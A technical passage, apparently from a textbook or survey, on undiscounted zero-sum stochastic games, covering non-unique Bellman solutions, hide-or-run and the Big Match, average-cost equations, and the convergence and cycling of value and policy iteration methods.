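A discount factor simplifies the theory, but many games have no natural one. A pursuer may want to catch a target at the lowest total cost, and a factory that will run for decades should keep its costs low in later years as well as early ones. With α = 1, the inequality ‖TJ − TJ′‖ ≤ α‖J − J′‖ guarantees only that T never moves two functions further apart. Banach's theorem no longer applies, so some results that relied on it need other proofs, and others no longer hold.

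### Waiting forever

Suppose that only the minimizer acts. In each round it can wait for free or stop at a cost of 1, so the equation is

J = min(J, 1).

Without discounting, the Bellman equation can have many solutions. Suppose the minimizer can either stop at a cost of 1 or wait at no cost, so that the equation is J = min{1, J}. Every J ≤ 1 solves this equation. The value of the game is 0, because the minimizer can wait forever. The largest solution, 1, is the lowest cost among policies that are certain to stop.

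Even a tiny cost of waiting changes the result. If each round of waiting costs 0.001, the equation is J = min(0.001 + J, 1). Its only solution is 1, which is also the value, since waiting forever now has infinite cost. If the minimizer instead gains 0.001 per round of waiting, the equation has no solution and the value is −∞.

Bertsekas (2017) found the same pattern in a large class of one-player problems with nonnegative costs, in which the decision maker tries to reach a cost-free destination. Within a suitable class of functions, the smallest solution is the optimal cost, and the largest is the optimal cost over policies that reach the destination. Applying T repeatedly can lead to either one, depending on the starting function. In the example, T leaves 0 unchanged but maps 5 to 1. The linear-quadratic game, also undiscounted, has a second solution too.

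If costs can be negative, the running total may not converge. Suppose play alternates forever between a state that costs 1 and a state that costs −1. The running total is 1, 0, 1, 0, … from the first state and −1, 0, −1, 0, … from the second. If we define the total cost as the highest number to which the running total keeps returning, the two states have costs 1 and 0. Add a start state from which play moves to each of them at zero cost with probability 1/2. The expected running total from there is always 0, but the Bellman equation gives ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½. Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, warn that when a problem has cycles whose cost is zero or negative, even the optimal cost may not satisfy the equation.

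### When play always ends

In the section on contraction, we saw that a weighted norm can take the place of discounting if every pair of policies reaches the terminal state with probability one. The weights have a simple meaning. Let ξ(x) be the largest expected number of rounds for which the players could keep the game going from state x if they cooperated. After one round, the game lasts at most ξ(y) more rounds on average from the next state y, so

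1 + Σ_y p(y | x,u,v) ξ(y) ≤ ξ(x) for all u and v.

Dividing by ξ(x) gives

Σ_y p(y | x,u,v) ξ(y)/ξ(x) ≤ 1 − 1/ξ(x).

T is therefore a contraction with factor 1 − 1/L, where L is the largest of the numbers ξ(x). The players can make the matching game last two rounds on average by matching every time, so its factor is 1/2. A game that they could prolong to an average of 1,000 rounds has a factor of 0.999. If the minimizer can wait forever, L is infinite and the argument fails.

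### When only some policies end the game

Bertsekas uses the word "semicontractive" for problems in which T_{μ,ν} is a contraction for some pairs of policies but not for others. The theory began with problems that have one decision maker. A policy is proper if it reaches the terminal state with probability one from every state, and improper otherwise. If at least one policy is proper and every improper policy has infinite cost from at least one state, then the optimal cost is the only solution of the Bellman equation, and repeated application of T converges to it from any starting point. *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, points out that even then T may not be a contraction if some policies are improper.

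The problem whose waiting cost is 0.001 meets these conditions. T raises both 0 and 0.5 by 0.001, so the distance between them stays the same. Reaching the solution from 0 takes 1,000 applications of T.

*Stochastic Shortest Path Games* (Patek and Bertsekas, 1999) extends the idea to two players. The minimizer tries to reach the terminal state at minimum cost, and the maximizer interferes. The paper assumes that the minimizer has a policy that ends the game with probability one whatever the maximizer does, and that every pair of policies under which the game might never end has infinite cost from at least one state. These assumptions suit pursuit games in which the pursuer can always catch the evader eventually and every delay adds to the pursuer's cost.

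The assumption excludes games in which delay hurts the maximizer. Suppose that only the maximizer can end the game, that it collects 5 when it does, and that it pays 1 for each round of delay. The equation J = max(J − 1, 5) has one solution, 5, which is the value of the game. The game still violates the assumption, because the minimizer can't end it and endless play costs the minimizer −∞.

Yu (2014), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Games and Q-Learning*, treats the players alike. The conditions are as follows:

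- The minimizer has a stationary policy that keeps the total below +∞ against every stationary policy of the maximizer.
- The maximizer has a stationary policy that keeps the total above −∞ against every stationary policy of the minimizer.
- If a pair of stationary policies might go on forever, its total is +∞ or −∞ from at least one state.

Yu assumes that the game has finitely many states and satisfies continuity conditions, and that the order of moves does not matter in any round. Under these assumptions, Yu proves that the game has a finite value, that this value is the only solution of the Bellman equation, and that both players have stationary equilibrium policies.

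The proof relies on what Yu calls essentially proper policies. A minimizer policy μ is essentially proper if the maximizer can end the game against it, and would lose an infinite amount from some state by using any reply that might prolong the game forever. The policy need not end the game by itself. Against such a μ, the maximizer faces a one-player problem of the kind described above, so T̄_μ, the operator that fixes μ and lets the maximizer respond, has exactly one fixed point, and applying T̄_μ repeatedly converges to it from any start. Yu also shows that μ is essentially proper whenever T̄_μJ ≤ J for some J.

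Suppose that J and J′ both solve the Bellman equation, and let μ′ be greedy for J′. Then T̄_{μ′}J′ = J′, so μ′ is essentially proper. Applying T̄_{μ′} repeatedly to J then converges to J′, and the monotonicity argument from the section on contraction gives J ≤ J′. Swapping the two functions gives J′ ≤ J, so they are equal. To prove existence, Yu starts from the worst-case cost of an essentially proper minimizer policy and applies T repeatedly. The resulting sequence of functions is nonincreasing, and an essentially proper maximizer policy bounds it below, so it converges.

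These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In one of Yu's examples, all costs are zero and either player can end the game. If neither ever does, the total cost is 0 rather than infinite, which violates the third condition. The game still has value 0, and 0 is the only solution of the Bellman equation.

### A correct value and a useless policy

In the game hide-or-run, the fixed point is unique and equals the value, but the maximizer's greedy policy is as bad as possible. *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) adapts the game from a 1981 paper by Kumar and Shiau. Yu attributes a game with the same rules to Hugh Everett.

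The maximizer is hiding behind a hill and wants to get home dry. The minimizer has a single snowball. In each round, the maximizer hides or runs, and the minimizer simultaneously waits or throws. Getting home dry is worth 1 to the maximizer. If the minimizer throws while the maximizer hides, the snowball misses and the maximizer can then get home safely.

| | Maximizer hides | Maximizer runs |
|---|---|---|
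| Minimizer waits | Another round | 1 |
| Minimizer throws | 1 | 0 |

If the maximizer hides and the minimizer waits forever, the payoff is 0.

Let J be the value of another round, and let the maximizer run with probability r. The expected payoff is (1−r)J + r if the minimizer waits and 1−r if it throws. For J between 0 and 1, the maximizer's best choice makes these equal, which gives r = (1−J)/(2−J) and a payoff of 1/(2−J). The Bellman equation is therefore

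J = 1/(2−J), or (J−1)² = 0,

and its only solution is 1. No number outside that range solves the equation either.

The value is 1. A maximizer who runs with probability r in every round eventually gets home unless the minimizer throws in the same round that the maximizer runs. Whenever the minimizer throws, the maximizer runs in that round with probability r, so the policy guarantees at least 1−r.

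But at J = 1 the formula gives r = 0. Hiding is the only greedy action, because any chance of running lowers the guarantee in that round. A maximizer who always hides gets 0 against a minimizer who always waits. The proof that greedy policies guarantee the value fails here because the remainder E[J*(xₖ)], the value still to come after k rounds, stays at 1 instead of going to 0 as it does with discounting.

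*Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (2024) shows that no other policy guarantees exactly 1. If the maximizer never runs, the minimizer can wait forever. Otherwise, there is a first round in which the maximizer runs with positive probability, and the minimizer can save the snowball for that round.

The finite versions of the game give the maximizer better policies than the exact solution does. Applying T repeatedly from 0 gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, so the k-round game has value k/(k+1), and the maximizer runs in its first round with probability 1/(k+1). Running with that same probability in every round guarantees k/(k+1) in the unlimited game. Stopping the computation after 99 rounds therefore gives a policy that guarantees 0.99, whereas the policy from the exact solution guarantees 0. Convergence is slow, because the error after k applications is 1/(k+1), whereas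 a contraction reduces it by a fixed factor each time.

Hide-or-run is a recursive game, in which payoffs occur only when play ends and endless play has payoff zero. Everett (1955) introduced this class in *Recursive Games* and proved that recursive games with finitely many states and actions have a value and stationary ε-optimal policies. *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration* (2010) notes that these policies may have to depend on ε, as they do in hide-or-run.

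The difficulty comes from the simultaneous choices. If a maximizer alone can either wait without penalty or stop and collect 1, the equation is J = max(J, 1), and waiting and stopping are both greedy at J = 1. Waiting forever again yields 0, but the maximizer can stop instead. More generally, *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* (2022) restates the known result that both players have optimal deterministic stationary policies in finite turn-based games where one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent it. With infinitely many states, the maximizer may lack an optimal policy even without an opponent.

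### Keeping the opponent below the value

Every minimizer policy in hide-or-run is optimal in the usual sense, because the payoff never exceeds the game's value of 1. *Beyond Optimality* (Asadi, Brice and Henzinger, 2026) shows that some are nevertheless better than others. Suppose the minimizer secretly tosses a coin before the game. On heads it never throws, and on tails it throws with probability 1/2 in each round. If the maximizer always hides, it gets 0 on heads and 1 on tails, for an average of 1/2. If it hides for n rounds and then runs, the snowball hits it with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺², so it can get as close to 1 as it likes by hiding for longer, but can't reach 1.

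Asadi and colleagues call such a policy hyperoptimal. No stationary minimizer policy is hyperoptimal in hide-or-run. If the minimizer throws with a fixed positive probability, hiding forever yields 1, and if it never throws, running yields 1.

The minimizer may have no hyperoptimal policy even when the maximizer has no optimal one. Asadi and colleagues show this by changing one payoff, so that a throw at a hiding maximizer yields 1/2 instead of 1. The value falls to 1/2, and the maximizer still has no optimal policy, but it can get at least 1/2 against any minimizer policy. If the minimizer throws with probability above 1/2 in every round, hiding forever yields 1/2. Otherwise, the maximizer can hide until a round where that probability is 1/2 or less and then run, which yields at least 1/2.

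They also prove that a hyperoptimal policy, whenever one exists, has a simple form in games with only one live state and in recursive games where the minimizer never receives money. In each state, a private coin tossed at the start selects one of two stationary optimal policies.

### Average cost

If costs keep coming forever, their total is usually infinite, and we can compare policies by their average cost per round instead. Suppose that the long-run average under good play is the same number λ from every state. The value of a k-round game should then be roughly Jₖ(x) = kλ + h(x), where h records the lasting advantage or disadvantage of the starting state. Substituting this into Jₖ₊₁ = TJₖ gives the average-cost equation:

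λ + h(x) = inf over u of sup over v of [ g(x,u,v) + Σ_y p(y | x,u,v) h(y) ].

The number λ is the gain, and h is the relative value function. Only differences in h matter, since adding a constant to h gives another solution.

For example, suppose that the players each pick 1 or 2 in secret in state A. If the picks match, the minimizer pays 1 and play stays in A. Otherwise the minimizer pays nothing, and the players spend one round in state B, with no payment, before returning to A. Set h(A) = 0. The equation for B is λ + h(B) = 0, so h(B) = −λ. The table for A then has 1 on the diagonal and −λ elsewhere. Its value is (1−λ)/2, and setting this equal to λ gives λ = 1/3. We can also calculate λ directly. Both players pick 1 or 2 with equal probability under optimal play, so half the rounds in A lead to a round in B. Play therefore spends two thirds of its time in A, where the average payment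 is 1/2, which again gives λ = 1/3.

The proof that λ is the value adds up one-round inequalities again. If μ attains the infimum in every state, then against any maximizer policy

E[g₀ + g₁ + … + gₖ₋₁] ≤ kλ + h(x) − E[h(xₖ)].

If h is bounded, the two terms with h, divided by k, go to zero as k grows, so the remainder that caused the problem in hide-or-run does not affect the limiting average here. A saddle-point policy for the maximizer gives the opposite inequality. In the example, h varies by 1/3, so over 100 rounds of equilibrium play the expected average is within 1/300 of λ.

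### When the average-cost equation has a solution

A single gain λ makes sense only if the average doesn't depend on the starting state. If play can never leave either of two states, one costing 0 per round and the other 1, the equation requires λ to be both 0 and 1. Equal averages still don't guarantee a solution. Federgruen (1980), in *Successive Approximation Methods in Undiscounted Stochastic Games*, states that for a finite game with the same average value in every state, the equation has a solution exactly when the players have stationary equilibrium policies. Any saddle-point actions taken from a solution then form a pair of such policies.

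Discounted games provide a test. Let J_α be the solution for discount factor α, fix a state z, and write h_α(x) = J_α(x) − J_α(z). Subtracting αJ_α(z) from both sides of the discounted equation gives

(1−α)J_α(z) + h_α(x) = inf over u of sup over v of [ g(x,u,v) + α Σ_y p(y | x,u,v) h_α(y) ].

If the numbers h_α(x) stay bounded as α approaches 1, then all the quantities involved converge along some sequence of discount factors, and their limits solve the average-cost equation. *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (Wang and Si, 2025) proves that this condition is also necessary in the robust decision problem from the previous section, with nature's choices independent across states.

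They then look for conditions that are easier to check. One is that for every stationary minimizer policy, nature be able to steer play from any state to any other. With a compact set of minimizer actions, this guarantees a solution. To see why, suppose that stage costs lie between 0 and M and that nature needs at most N rounds on average to reach the most expensive state y. The delay costs nature little, because J_α(y) is at most M/(1−α) and waiting τ rounds reduces it by at most a fraction (1−α)τ. So

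J_α(x) ≥ J_α(y) − MN,

and this bound doesn't depend on α. If it is the minimizer who can always steer, the same reasoning solves the equation with the infimum and supremum exchanged. When both players' sets are convex and compact, that solution also solves the original equation.

A solution to the equation gives the minimizer a stationary policy that is optimal even against a history-dependent nature. Wang and Si find one case in which λ need not be the minimizer's best guarantee: when nature must keep to a stationary policy but the minimizer may base its actions on the history. This case resembles the learning problem in the previous section.

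Wang and Atia (2026), in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, let the gain depend on the state. Nature sees the minimizer's action before choosing the next-state distribution p from P(x,u). In our notation, they solve two equations together:

λ(x) = min over u of max over p of Σ_y p(y) λ(y),

λ(x) + h(x) = min over u of max over p of [ g(x,u) + Σ_y p(y) h(y) ].

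In the second equation, the players may use only choices that are optimal in the first, because over a long enough game any difference in the gain outweighs any one-time loss.

Suppose the minimizer can stay in state A at a cost of 1 per step or move for free to state B, where every later step is also free. The correct gain is 0 in both states. Without the first equation and its restriction, λ(A) = 1, λ(B) = 0, h(A) = 0 and h(B) = 10 would also be a solution, since staying in A gives 1 + h(A) = 1, moving gives 0 + h(B) = 10, and the smaller of these equals λ(A) + h(A). These values violate the first equation, because moving to B lowers the gain to 0.

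Wang and Atia prove that every finite solution of the equations gives the correct average cost from every state, along with stationary policies that remain an equilibrium even when players may use history-dependent policies. A solution exists if each P(x,u) is a polytope, a set with finitely many corners. With curved sets, a solution may not exist, partly because the average cost can change discontinuously with the transition probabilities. For example, suppose a state with cost 0 moves at each step with probability ε to a state with cost 1 forever, and otherwise stays where it is. The average cost is 1 for every positive ε and 0 for ε = 0. The minimizer still has an optimal deterministic stationary policy when the sets are curved, but the equations may not produce it.

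For players who care about risk, the average-cost equation becomes multiplicative. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms for zero-sum stochastic games with the risk-sensitive average criterion*, study

Λh(x) = min over u of max over v of E[ exp(θg) h(y) ],

where g is the random stage cost, y is the next state and θ > 0 measures the aversion to risk. The value is (1/θ) ln Λ. If the matching game in secret repeats forever, with a match costing 1, then Λ = (1 + e^θ)/2. For θ = 1 the value is about 0.62, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5.

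They assume that under every pair of deterministic stationary policies, play can get from any state to any other. To check this, one can compute the smallest probability, over all policies and all pairs of states, of getting from one state to the other within as many rounds as there are states. The assumption holds exactly when this probability is positive. The assumption ensures that the equation has a solution and that the players have stationary equilibrium policies.

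### The Big Match

Gillette published a game in 1957 that shows how badly stationary policies can do under the average criterion. Blackwell and Ferguson solved it in 1968 and called it the Big Match. In each round, the minimizer secretly picks 0 or 1 and the maximizer guesses the number. A correct guess earns the maximizer 1. Play continues until the maximizer first guesses 1, and the payment from that round then repeats in every later round.

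| | Maximizer guesses 0 | Maximizer guesses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimizer picks 0 | 1, and play continues | 0 in every round from now on |
| Minimizer picks 1 | 0, and play continues | 1 in every round from now on |

The value is 1/2. The minimizer can guarantee it by tossing a fair coin each round, since every guess is then right half the time.

No stationary policy guarantees the maximizer more than 0. If the maximizer never guesses 1, the minimizer always picks 1. If the maximizer guesses 1 with the same positive probability in every round, the minimizer always picks 0, and the maximizer eventually guesses 1 and gets nothing from then on.

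Letting the probability depend on the round number doesn't help. The minimizer can pick 0 until the chance that the maximizer's first guess of 1 is still to come falls below ε, and then pick 1 forever. The long-run average is then at most ε.

In Blackwell and Ferguson's policy, the maximizer chooses a whole number N and guesses 1 with probability 1/(m+1)², where m is N plus the number of times the minimizer has picked 0, minus the number of times it has picked 1. After many zeros, guessing 0 has earned a high payoff, so the maximizer risks guessing 1 less often. It takes that risk more often when many ones have kept its payoff low, and at m = 0 it guesses 1 for certain.

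To see what this guarantees, let

F(m) = m/(2(m+1)).

If the minimizer picks 0, a guess of 1 leads to a permanent payment of 0, and otherwise m rises by 1. The expected value of what follows is

[m(m+2)/(m+1)²] · (m+1)/(2(m+2)) = m/(2(m+1)) = F(m).

If m is positive and the minimizer picks 1, a guess of 1 leads to a permanent payment of 1, and otherwise m falls by 1. The expected value is then

1/(m+1)² + [m(m+2)/(m+1)²] · (m−1)/(2m) = F(m).

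So neither pick lowers the expectation of F. F is 0 at m = 0, so the maximizer can't end up with less than 0 there.

If the maximizer never guesses 1, its score is the number of zeros the minimizer picks. Since m never falls below 0, the ones never outnumber the zeros by more than N, so the long-run average is at least 1/2, which is more than F(m) for any m. The policy therefore guarantees F(N) = N/(2(N+1)), which is 0.45 for N = 9 and 0.495 for N = 99.

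With N = 9, the maximizer first guesses 1 with probability 1/100. Against a minimizer who always picks 0, the probability of ever guessing 1 is only 1/10, even over infinitely many rounds. A stationary policy that guesses 1 with any positive probability each round would eventually guess 1 with certainty.

The maximizer can't guarantee exactly 1/2, for much the same reason that it can't guarantee 1 in hide-or-run. Against a minimizer who always picks 1, the maximizer must guess 1 at some point to get more than 0. The minimizer can therefore pick 1 until the first round in which the maximizer guesses 1 with positive probability p, pick 0 in that round, and toss a fair coin from then on. The expected average is then (1−p)/2, which is less than 1/2.

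The equation for the gain fails to help in the same way. If another round has gain 1/2, the maximizer's only optimal choice is to guess 0, but guessing 0 forever earns 0. Wang and Atia's guarantee for stationary policies doesn't carry over, because the players here choose simultaneously. Wang and Si cite an adaptation of the Big Match to robust decision problems in which a history-dependent policy does strictly better than any stationary one.

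Thuijsman and Vrieze (1987) examined a related game with total payments in *The Bad Match; A Total Reward Stochastic Game*. They considered games whose average value is 0 from every state, so that a finite total is conceivable. They wrote that it was unknown whether all such games have a value under their criterion. Yu reports that they showed the value exists and is finite if both players also have stationary policies that are optimal for the average payment.

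### Letting the discount factor approach 1

Since discounted games always have a solution, we might hope to solve an undiscounted game by choosing α very close to 1. In hide-or-run with discounting, the equation becomes J = 1/(2−αJ), and its solution between 0 and 1 is

J_α = 1/(1 + √(1−α)).

The discounted value J_α is 0.909 for α = 0.99 and 0.990 for α = 0.9999, and it approaches the undiscounted value, 1, as α → 1. The maximizer's optimal policy in the discounted game is to run with probability 1 − J_α, so the same policy secures J_α in the undiscounted game.

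Fractional powers like this square root are typical. Bewley and Kohlberg proved in 1976 that in every game with finitely many states and actions, the discounted values have an expansion in fractional powers of 1−α when α is close enough to 1. Therefore (1−α)J_α(x), the discounted value expressed as an average per round, converges to a limit in every state. They also showed that the value of the k-round game, divided by k, converges to the same limit.

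Even when the average value per round converges, the total value over k rounds can differ greatly from k times the limit. Suppose that in hide-or-run, a player who gets home receives 1 in that round and in every later one. The k-round value is then less than k by an amount that grows roughly like √k and is about 9 for 100 rounds. Federgruen notes that with one decision maker, such a difference always stays bounded. In a game, it stays bounded if the average-cost equation has a solution.

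The limit of the values also exists in the Big Match, where the discounted value is 1/2 per round for every α. The maximizer's optimal discounted policy guesses 1 with probability (1−α)/(2−α), which is about 0.0099 for α = 0.99. But however close α is to 1, this policy secures only 0 in the average-cost game, as does every other stationary policy.

Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that in every game with finitely many states and actions, and for every ε > 0, each player has a single policy that guarantees the limit of the discounted values to within ε. The same policy works in all sufficiently long finite games and for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1, so the players don't need to know exactly how long the game will last. The limit is therefore called the uniform value.

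Under Mertens and Neyman's policies, the player uses an optimal action from a discounted game in each round, with a discount factor α that depends on the payments so far. A maximizer raises α toward 1 when it has been doing well and lowers it, becoming less patient, when it has been doing badly. In the Big Match, a lower α means a higher chance of guessing 1, which is also how Blackwell and Ferguson's maximizer responds to falling behind.

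The theorem requires finite action sets or some substitute condition. Wang and Si list several average-cost games with infinitely many actions that have no value.

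## Value iteration and policy iteration

We can write down the solution of the linear-quadratic game directly, but we can do this for few other games. The three classic algorithms for discounted games with finitely many states and actions are value iteration, Hoffman and Karp's policy iteration, and Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's policy iteration, which is faster but does not always converge.

The following game is small enough to run all three by hand. It has one live state, and α = 0.8. In each round, the minimizer can pay 0.2 and play another round, or let the maximizer choose. If the minimizer lets the maximizer choose, the maximizer can collect 0.5 and end the game, or play another round for free. The Bellman equation is

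J = min{0.2 + 0.8J, max{0.5, 0.8J}},

and its solution is J* = 0.5. At that value, paying 0.2 and continuing costs 0.6 in total. Letting the maximizer choose costs 0.5, because the maximizer prefers 0.5 now to 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.4 later. The equation stays the same if the players choose in secret, because the table has a saddle point without mixing for every J.

### Value iteration

Value iteration starts from any function J, often 0, and applies T until J hardly changes. Each round has two steps:

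1. For each state x, build the table with entries a_ij(x) + α Σ_y q_xy(i,j) J(y).
2. Solve each matrix game and make its value the new J(x).

The algorithm can stop once the residual r = ‖TJ − J‖ is small enough. Badger and colleagues showed that neither player can gain more than 2αr/(1−α) by deviating from the saddle-point policies for J.

With S states, n rows and m columns, each round takes up to S²nm multiplications to build the tables and S linear programs to solve them. For 1,000 states and ten actions per player, that is up to 100 million multiplications and 1,000 linear programs. If the maximizer sees the minimizer's action, no linear programs are needed, because the minimizer picks the row with the smallest maximum.

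In the example, value iteration from 0 gives 0.2, 0.36, 0.488 and 0.5. It reaches J* exactly because TJ is 0.5 for every J between 0.375 and 0.625. In most games, the iterates get closer to J* without reaching it. Federgruen explains that we can't expect an exact algorithm with finitely many arithmetic operations, because the value of a game may not belong to the same number system as its costs and probabilities. For example, the version of the matching game that can continue only after a match on 1 has value (√17 − 3)/2. Its costs and probabilities are all rational, but adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing rational numbers never produces √17.

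One variant of value iteration updates a single state at a time and uses each new value immediately. Van der Wal (1984), in *Stochastic Dynamic Programming*, credits the version for games to Kushner and Chamberlain (1969). Updating J(x) brings it within α‖J − J*‖ of J*(x) and leaves the other values unchanged. Once every state has been updated, the bound on the largest error is therefore multiplied by α, as in an ordinary round.

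Value iteration can be slow when α is close to 1, even if the best actions never change. Suppose the only action costs 0.01 in every round and α = 0.99. The total discounted cost is 1, but value iteration from 0 needs 459 iterations to come within 0.01 of it. Solving the linear equation J = 0.01 + 0.99J gives 1 immediately. Policy iteration solves equations like this one to find the full cost of a policy before changing it.

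### Solving the maximizer's problem in every round

Howard introduced policy iteration in 1960 for problems with one decision maker. Hoffman and Karp's version for games, from 1966, repeats two steps:

1. Policy evaluation: fix the minimizer's policy μ and find J_μ, its cost against a worst-case response, by solving J_μ = T̄_μJ_μ.
2. Policy improvement: solve the matrix game in each state with J_μ as the future cost. The minimizer's optimal mixed actions form the new policy.

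In the example, suppose the minimizer starts with the policy of always paying 0.2. The evaluation equation is J = 0.2 + 0.8J, so this policy costs 1. With a future cost of 1, paying 0.2 costs 1, while letting the maximizer choose costs max{0.5, 0.8} = 0.8, so the minimizer switches. The new evaluation equation is J = max{0.5, 0.8J}, whose solution is 0.5. At 0.5 the minimizer has no reason to switch again, so the algorithm stops.

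The improvement step never makes the policy worse. If μ′ is the new policy, then

T̄_{μ′}J_μ = TJ_μ ≤ T̄_μJ_μ = J_μ.

Applying T̄_{μ′} repeatedly, as in the section on contraction, gives J_{μ′} ≤ TJ_μ ≤ J_μ. Since J_{μ′} can't be below J*, it is at least as close to J* as TJ_μ is. Each round therefore reduces the error at least as much as applying T to J_μ would.

*Policy iteration algorithm for zero-sum multichain stochastic games with mean payoff* (2012) says that analyses of policy iteration usually rely on this kind of monotonicity, because it implies that the algorithm never selects the same policy twice. In a finite turn-based game, where deterministic policies are enough, the algorithm must therefore stop after finitely many rounds. When the players randomize, there are infinitely many policies, so in general the algorithm converges only in the limit.

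According to Federgruen, the algorithm also converges without discounting if, under every pair of deterministic stationary policies, play keeps returning to every state.

The drawback is that each round requires solving a full one-player decision problem in addition to the S matrix games, because the maximizer still has to choose the best action in every state when μ is fixed in the evaluation step. To save work, we can solve this problem approximately by applying T̄_μ to the current J only m times. With m = 1 this is value iteration, since T̄_μJ = TJ when μ is greedy for J. As m grows, the method approaches Hoffman and Karp's. Van der Wal calls such methods value-oriented. They also converge in discounted games, but Bertsekas points out that each application of T̄_μ still involves a maximization over v in every state.

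### Fixing both policies

Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a cheaper evaluation in 1969. Their algorithm holds both players' policies fixed:

1. Policy evaluation: given μ and ν, find J_{μ,ν} by solving J_{μ,ν} = T_{μ,ν}J_{μ,ν}.
2. Policy improvement: solve the matrix game in each state with J_{μ,ν} as the future cost, and use both players' optimal mixed actions as the new μ and ν.

The evaluation step solves a system of S linear equations in S unknowns and involves no optimization. Solving the system by Gaussian elimination takes on the order of S³ operations. The improvement step takes as much computation as one round of value iteration.

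We can compare the three algorithms on the earlier game with stage costs 3, 1, 0 and 3, whose value is 2. All three start by solving the table for J = 0. Their distances from the value are then:

| Round | Value iteration | Hoffman and Karp | Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.571 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 0.000016 |
| 3 | 0.0014 | 0.0038 | 0.000000000002 |

This speed is typical of Newton's method. To solve J = F(J), Newton's method replaces F by its tangent at the current J, solves the resulting linear equation and repeats. The tangent to T at J is T_{μ,ν}, where μ and ν are the saddle-point policies for J. A small change in J also changes the saddle-point actions slightly, but the change in actions has no first-order effect on the value, because each player's action is a best reply to the other's. Solving J = T_{μ,ν}J is therefore one Newton step for the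 Bellman equation. If T is smooth near J*, the error after each step is at most a constant times the square of the previous error.

Bertsekas reports that in computational studies, the algorithm needed few rounds and was much faster than its competitors when it converged.

### Why the algorithm can cycle

In the example with α = 0.8, the algorithm does not converge but alternates between J = 0 and J = 1. At J = 0, the minimizer prefers a cost of 0.2 to letting the maximizer collect 0.5. Incurring 0.2 at every stage has a total discounted cost of 1, so the evaluation step gives J = 1. At J = 1, the minimizer lets the maximizer choose, and the maximizer continues at zero stage cost because 0.8 · 1 is more than 0.5. Under these policies the game continues forever at zero cost, so the next evaluation gives J = 0 again.

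This cycle occurs only because both players have a choice. If the maximizer had to collect 0.5 whenever it could, the equation would be J = min{0.2 + 0.8J, 0.5}, and Newton's method would go from 0 to 1 and then to the solution, 0.5. If instead the minimizer always had to let the maximizer choose, the equation would be J = max{0.5, 0.8J}, and Newton's method would go from 1 to 0 and then to the solution, again 0.5.

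When there is only a minimizer, each component of TJ is a minimum of affine functions of J, one for each action. It is therefore concave, and every tangent lies on or above its graph. The solution of each linearized equation is the cost of a policy, so it can't be below J*. From the first evaluation on, the iterates can only fall toward J*. When there is only a maximizer, T is convex, and the iterates rise toward J* from below.

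With both players, TJ is a minimum of maxima, which may be neither concave nor convex. In the example, its three pieces are:

| Range of J | TJ | Slope | Next Newton iterate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.375 | 0.2 + 0.8J | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.625 | 0.8J | 0.8 | 0 |

The graph bends downward at 0.375, where the minimizer switches, and upward at 0.625, where the maximizer switches. Newton's method finds the solution in one step if it starts between these two points, but from any start below 0.375 or above 0.625, it ends up alternating between 0 and 1. The slope of T never exceeds 0.8, so T is a contraction, and value iteration converges from every start.

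We can also see the failure in terms of policies. J_μ is an upper bound on the value because it is the cost of μ against the maximizer's best reply. J_{μ,ν} is the cost of one pair of policies and can be above or below the value. The new pair may therefore be no better for either player than the old one.

In 1978, van der Wal published a counterexample, which contradicted a convergence proof from five years earlier. Ren, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothing Policy Iteration for Zero-sum Markov Games*, work through it. There is one live state, α = 3/4, and the stage costs are negative, so the minimizer receives money:

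| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −3, play continues | −6, play continues with probability 1/3 |
| Row 2 | −2, play continues | −1, play continues |

If the players start with row 1 and column 1, keeping to that pair costs −3/(1−¾) = −12. With −12 as the future cost, the table has entries −12 and −9 in row 1 and −11 and −10 in row 2. Its saddle point is row 2 and column 2, and keeping to that pair costs −1/(1−¾) = −4. With −4 as the future cost, the entries are −6 and −7 in row 1 and −5 and −4 in row 2. The saddle point is row 1 and column 1 again, so the algorithm alternates between −12 and −4. The game's value is −8, which the players reach by choosing row 1 and column 2. Hoffman and Karp's algorithm, starting from a minimizer who picks each row with probability 1/2, evaluates that policy at −7 and the next at −8.

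The problem can also affect methods that use neural networks. Ren and colleagues trained a simulated car to follow a path while an adversary disturbed its sideways velocity. An existing method, which they describe as a neural-network version of Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's algorithm, had an average total cost of about 280 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 380. Training without any adversary gave about 21. Their own method gave about 5.2. It differs from the existing method only in how it evaluates the policies: it replaces the maximum over v by the smoother quantity

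(1/ρ) ln Σ_v ν(v) exp(ρ H(x,μ(x),v,J)),

which gives extra weight to the adversary's most damaging actions. As ρ grows, it approaches the true maximum over the actions to which ν gives positive probability. In van der Wal's game, evaluating the policy that costs −7 gives −7.62 with ρ = 1 and −7.12 with ρ = 10.

### Taking shorter steps

The cycle between 0 and 1 jumps over the solution each time. In 1991, Filar and Tolwinski proposed moving only part of the way from J to J_{μ,ν}. Their algorithm measures progress by the sum of the squared residuals,

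ψ(J) = Σₓ ((TJ)(x) − J(x))²,

which is 0 only at J*. It tries the full Newton step first and keeps shortening it until ψ falls by a required fraction of the decrease that the tangent predicts. This requirement is known as Armijo's rule.

The repair works in the example. At J = 0, ψ is 0.2² = 0.04. The full step to J = 1 leaves ψ at 0.04, so the algorithm rejects it. If the algorithm then halves the step, it reaches J = 0.5, where ψ is 0.

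Filar and Tolwinski claimed to have proved that the algorithm always converges. In 2016, Pérolat and colleagues found a gap in the proof but suspected that the algorithm worked anyway. Badger and colleagues showed that it can fail, using a game in which only the minimizer has a choice. In this game, α = 0.6 and the minimizer starts in a state that costs −0.707, then moves either to a state that costs −0.5 per round or to one that costs 0.5 per round. Play stays in that second state forever.

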